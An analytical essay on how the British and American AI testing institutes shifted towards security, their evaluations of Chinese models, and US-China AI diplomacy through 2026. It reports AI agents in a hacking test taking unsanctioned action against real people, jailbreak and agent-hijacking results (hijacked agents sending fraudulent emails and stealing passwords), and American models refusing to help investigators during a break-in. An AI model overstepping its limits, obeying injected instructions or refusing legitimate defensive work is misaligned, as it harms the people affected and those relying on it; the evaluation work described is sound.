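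The institute has also moved closer to the centre of government. In early 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that in July a new government under Burnham broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move gives the institute political attention but doesn't put it under an intelligence agency. Its links with the security services aren't entirely new. According to the 2023 plan, only governments could test for national security dangers, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

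There is little sign that UK AISI became more secretive. In December 2025 it published its first report on trends in advanced AI. In a UK government statement, its technology chief, Jade Leung, called the report the most robust public evidence yet from a government body. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", a finding that a secretive agency would probably have tried to keep quiet.

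The clearest change is that the institute's stated aim is now to share its work with a narrower group. The 2023 plan promised to make its work "available to the world" and to share results, where safe, with other countries where people would use the models. China had attended the summit in Britain that month. UK AISI now lists "sharing findings with allies" among its aims, and DSIT's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the ministerial statement on the renaming, calls on "the democratic world" to maintain its leadership in AI. The institute still publishes a lot, so China can read much of its work.

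### The American centre turns to Chinese models

The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its duties lean heavily towards security, although its new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The centre must also assess the state of international competition in AI and look for "malign foreign influence" in rivals' models.

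The change is visible in the American institute's joint work with its British counterpart. In late 2024 the two institutes tested unreleased or newly updated American models, and in July 2026 they tested a Chinese one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Between those tests, the United States was not among the participants in the international network's third exercise.

The new duties didn't bring stable leadership or enough money. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June, a House of Representatives committee had advanced a bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise funding (Roll Call 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).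 Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, calls the centre underfunded and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. This comes closest to what critics of securitization fear, because the centre became less open and less independent. But the White House isn't a security agency, and a tiny office without a permanent head might publish less for reasons unrelated to security.

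In December 2025, the international network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". If anything, the new name makes the network sound more technical and less like a security alliance. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue their work on testing methods.

### How the centre tests Chinese models

The former official counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026), explains the method most fully. The centre treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and used all the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The chance that a model solves a task is then

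1 / [1 + exp(difficulty − ability)]

The centre converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own tests suggested that its model was about two months behind the leading American ones, but the centre, using different tests, put the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on a public maths exam, but 44% to 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. The centre had chosen its tests before it saw the results, and had reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that the model was running properly. These are good safeguards against a biased comparison, though outsiders can't inspect the private questions.

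| Models | Source | Ability | Safeguards and political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | NIST, September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | With a common trick for evading safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
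| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models | No results |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, 2026 | Similar to an American model released six months earlier | Blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese ones |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Averaged 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models | Safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks |

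The Kimi K3 results don't show which country's models would help a real attacker more, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. In a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, whereas the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The testers called their results preliminary, partly because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

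### "American vs. adversary AI"

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the September 2025 report on DeepSeek an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates". But according to MeriTalk, the report warned that its measurements had known limitations and that including models didn't "assert their superiority over any other model".

Commentators mostly followed Lutnick. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a "head-to-head matchup" that the United States was winning "for now". In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies compares the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". Huawei is a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that the United States has restricted.

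The framing doesn't seem to have determined the findings. In 2025 the centre reported that an American model cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which an office that existed only to promote American products would have had little reason to publish.

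But people who use the results to argue for restrictions can oversimplify them. The former official writes in Just Security that the centre has found Chinese models becoming more aligned with the Communist Party with every release, in English as well as Chinese. Yet the December 2025 report found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English. The article also calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak", although GLM-5.2's results were mixed.

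The same article describes how Washington could turn test results into restrictions. The Commerce Department could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models under the authority it used to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's software in 2024. Ongoing joint tests with allies would make such restrictions harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. The article also recommends adding non-members such as India, Israel and Taiwan to the testing effort. But a Chinese company has little reason to open an unreleased model to American testers if the results may help get it banned, even though governments are entitled to act on dangers they find and published evidence is a better basis for a ban than rumour.

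Secrecy can also come from hesitation. According to the former official, the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but leaders at the Commerce Department couldn't decide what to do with the results, which went unused for months. By contrast, the joint report on Kimi K3 came out a week after the model was released.

### How Beijing has replied

Chinese officials have objected mainly to the politics around their companies' models. Asked about DeepSeek in February 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman said China opposes "drawing ideological lines", according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025).

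The argument became angrier after Kimi K3 appeared. American officials accused Moonshot of building it partly by distilling an American model, and threatened sanctions. On 27 July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce called this "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". It said the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It did not dispute the hacking scores. The ministry ended its reply by asking for more dialogue on AI, so anger over one accusation evidently didn't rule out cooperation on other matters.

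President Xi had called for "a symphony of international cooperation" in Shanghai ten days earlier and warned countries against stretching the concept of national security. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which many see as a rival to American-led efforts. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly warns in The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that barriers raised in the name of security could stifle AI development everywhere.

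These complaints deserve some scepticism, because a lagging country benefits from open access to the leader's technology. China also guards its own secrets. For example, it refused to lend missile experts to the UN inspectors in Iraq.

### China's testers and the network

China has no single counterpart to the British institute. In early 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-backed research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment has described as China's AI safety institute. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, so China has people who can run the tests, but it's less obvious which office would sign a testing agreement.

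The renamings can't explain China's absence from the international network, which launched in November 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names and the Chinese association did not yet exist. Security worries may still have contributed to its absence, since governments can treat a subject as a security matter long before they rename an institute. But the new names probably make it harder for China to join later. A Chinese official would find a partnership with a "safety" institute easier to explain than one with a "security" institute that shares its findings with allies.

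### What a security framing can bring

Governments fund security more readily than many other subjects. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory on biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Four security programmes in the wider plan received £415 million, about two-thirds of the £621 million in itemised AI spending, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

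Treating AI as a security matter doesn't always bring enough funding. The American centre received a long list of security duties without the budget to match. Funding for national defence also may not cover work with rivals. Still, a well-funded institute has more to offer a partner and can better judge which findings are safe to share.

Classified expertise helps testers assess AI on the most dangerous subjects. According to Kyle's letter, the British institute works with the defence ministry's scientists on abilities with both civilian and military uses, and with the National Cyber Security Centre on hacking. Without these specialists, testers might not recognise a dangerous answer, but involving them also makes foreign partners warier.

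Treating AI as a security matter also gets leaders' attention. In September 2026, Jade Leung became vice-chair of Britain's AI Security Institute and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later, the institute's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). A crisis channel needs this kind of access so that somebody can get a decision quickly.

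### An agreement in the middle of a race

The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, so talk of a race doesn't make cooperation impossible. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" efforts to extract abilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry replied that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports a similar response from the foreign ministry. The White House announced the agreement 17 days after the accusation.

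Before the talks, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a single statement that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*). The administration had already rejected industry calls to slow AI development, citing the race with China. Chinese officials also pushed back against a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering".

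A country can compete hard and still want to know whether an intrusion was an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline because each feared the other's weapons. Security fears may therefore help a crisis channel even while they make joint testing harder, since a channel can work without giving a rival access to a model.

Talk of an AI race does more damage to agreements that would require restraint. Justin Boitano of the chip maker Nvidia told Politico that if the United States slowed down, the rest of the world "isn't going to slow down", according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*. Nvidia profits from faster development, but many people without that financial interest make the same argument. If officials in both capitals believe it, neither government will offer to slow down, and each will take the other's silence as confirmation that the other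 won't. The September agreement avoided this problem because it didn't require either side to slow down.

That may also be why the agreement was so modest, though nobody can tell whether the two governments would have promised more without the race. New American chip restrictions in November were already testing the improved relationship, according to analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

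### Two industries that need each other

Sherman argues that not every gain for Chinese AI is an American loss, because the two countries' AI sectors depend on each other. During the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face relied on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because American models had refused to help. A ban on Chinese models would have deprived it of that tool during the emergency. Sherman wants officials to judge models by how they perform in particular situations, using tests based on the experience of working cybersecurity specialists.

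One incident is too little evidence to tell how often American companies need Chinese models. Hugging Face might have managed with an American open-weight model, although CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. American providers could also give trusted investigators versions of their models with fewer safeguards, which would reduce the need for foreign models.

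But the dependence goes well beyond that incident. Just Security reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf use models from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in their products. Chinese developers in turn use American-designed chips, some of them smuggled, and rent computers abroad. The former official sees these links as weaknesses the United States should fix, while Sherman sees them as benefits it could lose. Both can be right about different links. A downloaded Chinese model can run on American computers without sending data to China, but it may still write insecure code or follow an attacker's instructions.

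The DeepSeek report found a problem of this last kind. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. Chinese users of DeepSeek face this danger too, so both governments would gain if DeepSeek fixed the weakness. American testers could describe it to DeepSeek privately, as security researchers often do with ordinary software, and publish the details after it is fixed.
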